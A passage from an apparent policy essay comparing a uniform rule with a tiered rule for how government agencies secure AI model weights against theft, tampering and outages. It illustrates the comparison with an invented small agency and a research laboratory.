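But PHP is also a reason not to expect too much from discretion. People who choose freely often choose the same popular product, and agencies that hold large models already depend on a few makers of AI chips. A well-written rule can reduce the danger by naming a method but not a product. Two agencies could encrypt their weights with modules from different suppliers, and two-person approval hardly depends on a product.

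### Two holders under two rules

An invented example may help show where the two sides disagree. A small civilian agency with 150 employees and one security specialist runs an unmodified open-weight model to summarise public comments. A government laboratory holds the weights of an unreleased trillion-parameter model without safeguards, which 40 researchers are testing.

Suppose both have to follow one rule with five requirements:

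- Encrypt stored weights and keep the keys elsewhere.
- Have two people approve every new copy.
- Check the weights' signed fingerprint whenever the model is loaded.
- Limit outgoing data to 1 megabit per second.
- Pay outsiders to attack the system once a year.

At the small agency, only the fingerprint check is clearly worth its cost. The cap would hardly inconvenience anyone reading summaries, but the file it would protect is already on the internet. The yearly attack test might find useful weaknesses, but the agency would probably do better to spend the money testing a system that holds people's personal details. Two-person approval would do some harm by discouraging the specialist from making spare copies, the cheapest protection against an outage.

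The laboratory has the opposite problem. It could pass every inspection and still be an easy target for a foreign intelligence service. At the permitted speed, an attacker who controlled an approved connection could take a compressed copy of the weights in 46 days, well within the year between tests. The rule also does not require the laboratory to vet its researchers or isolate its network.

A rule set midway between the laboratory's needs and the small agency's would suit neither. A stricter rule would help the laboratory, but the small agency would then need an isolated network and vetted staff to summarise public comments. It would probably give up and use a public chatbot, whose supplier could change the model without telling anyone.

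A tiered rule would base an agency's security requirements on the weights it holds. Every agency would check the weights' fingerprints, keep spare copies where secrecy permits, and patch its servers promptly. An agency that received weights in confidence, or trained them on nonpublic information, would also have to encrypt them, register each copy and get two approvals before making a new one. For weights whose theft could seriously harm the country, the agency would need vetted staff, an isolated network and a plan that covers the limit on outgoing data and regular attack tests. An outside body would have to approve that plan.

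| Holder and harm | One uniform rule | Tiered rule |
|---|---|---|
| Small agency: theft | Over-protected | No special protection, and none needed |
| Small agency: tampering | Adequately protected | Adequately protected |
| Small agency: loss of service | Slightly under-protected | Adequately protected |
| Laboratory: theft | Badly under-protected | Well protected if the plan is good |
| Laboratory: tampering | Protected against changes after approval | The same, with fewer people able to make changes |
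| Laboratory: loss of service | Adequately protected | Somewhat worse, with few spare copies and slow repairs |

The tiered rule is better for both, though the laboratory accepts a less reliable service in exchange for secrecy. The federal programme for chemical plants worked similarly while it lasted. It applied only to sites with certain quantities of dangerous chemicals, and officials then reviewed each site's security plan.

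Mitch and colleagues also favour tiers in two of the schemes they sketch for AI developers. One is a law that would sort models by the computing power used to train them. They expect it to give the strongest security and to cost companies the most. The other would extend FedRAMP to AI developers and sort them by how sensitive the government's data is and how much harm a failure would do. They expect it to achieve less, because a company that disliked the requirements could decline to sell to the government. Computing power is a convenient measure for developers, but for agencies it would, like a size threshold, miss small models fine-tuned on secret files.

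The hard part of any tiered rule is deciding which tier a model belongs in. An agency has a reason to pick the lowest tier, just as it has a reason to give a system a lower FIPS 199 rating. An honest mistake is perhaps more likely. If the small agency fine-tuned its model on confidential complaints, the new weights would belong in the middle tier, but its only security specialist might never hear about it. The rule could reduce both problems by basing the tier on where the weights and training data came from, which an inspector can check, and by requiring outside approval for any move to a lower tier. Such moves should be fairly common as public models catch up with secret ones.

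The tier should also follow the weights when they move. Suppose the small agency asked for a copy of the laboratory's new model. Under a rule that set requirements by agency size or mission, it could keep those weights on its ordinary server, and the laboratory's expensive precautions would protect very little. If the tier were tied to the weights, the agency would need the laboratory's level of security before it could receive them. It would do better to query the laboratory's copy through a text-only interface, if the laboratory could provide one safely.
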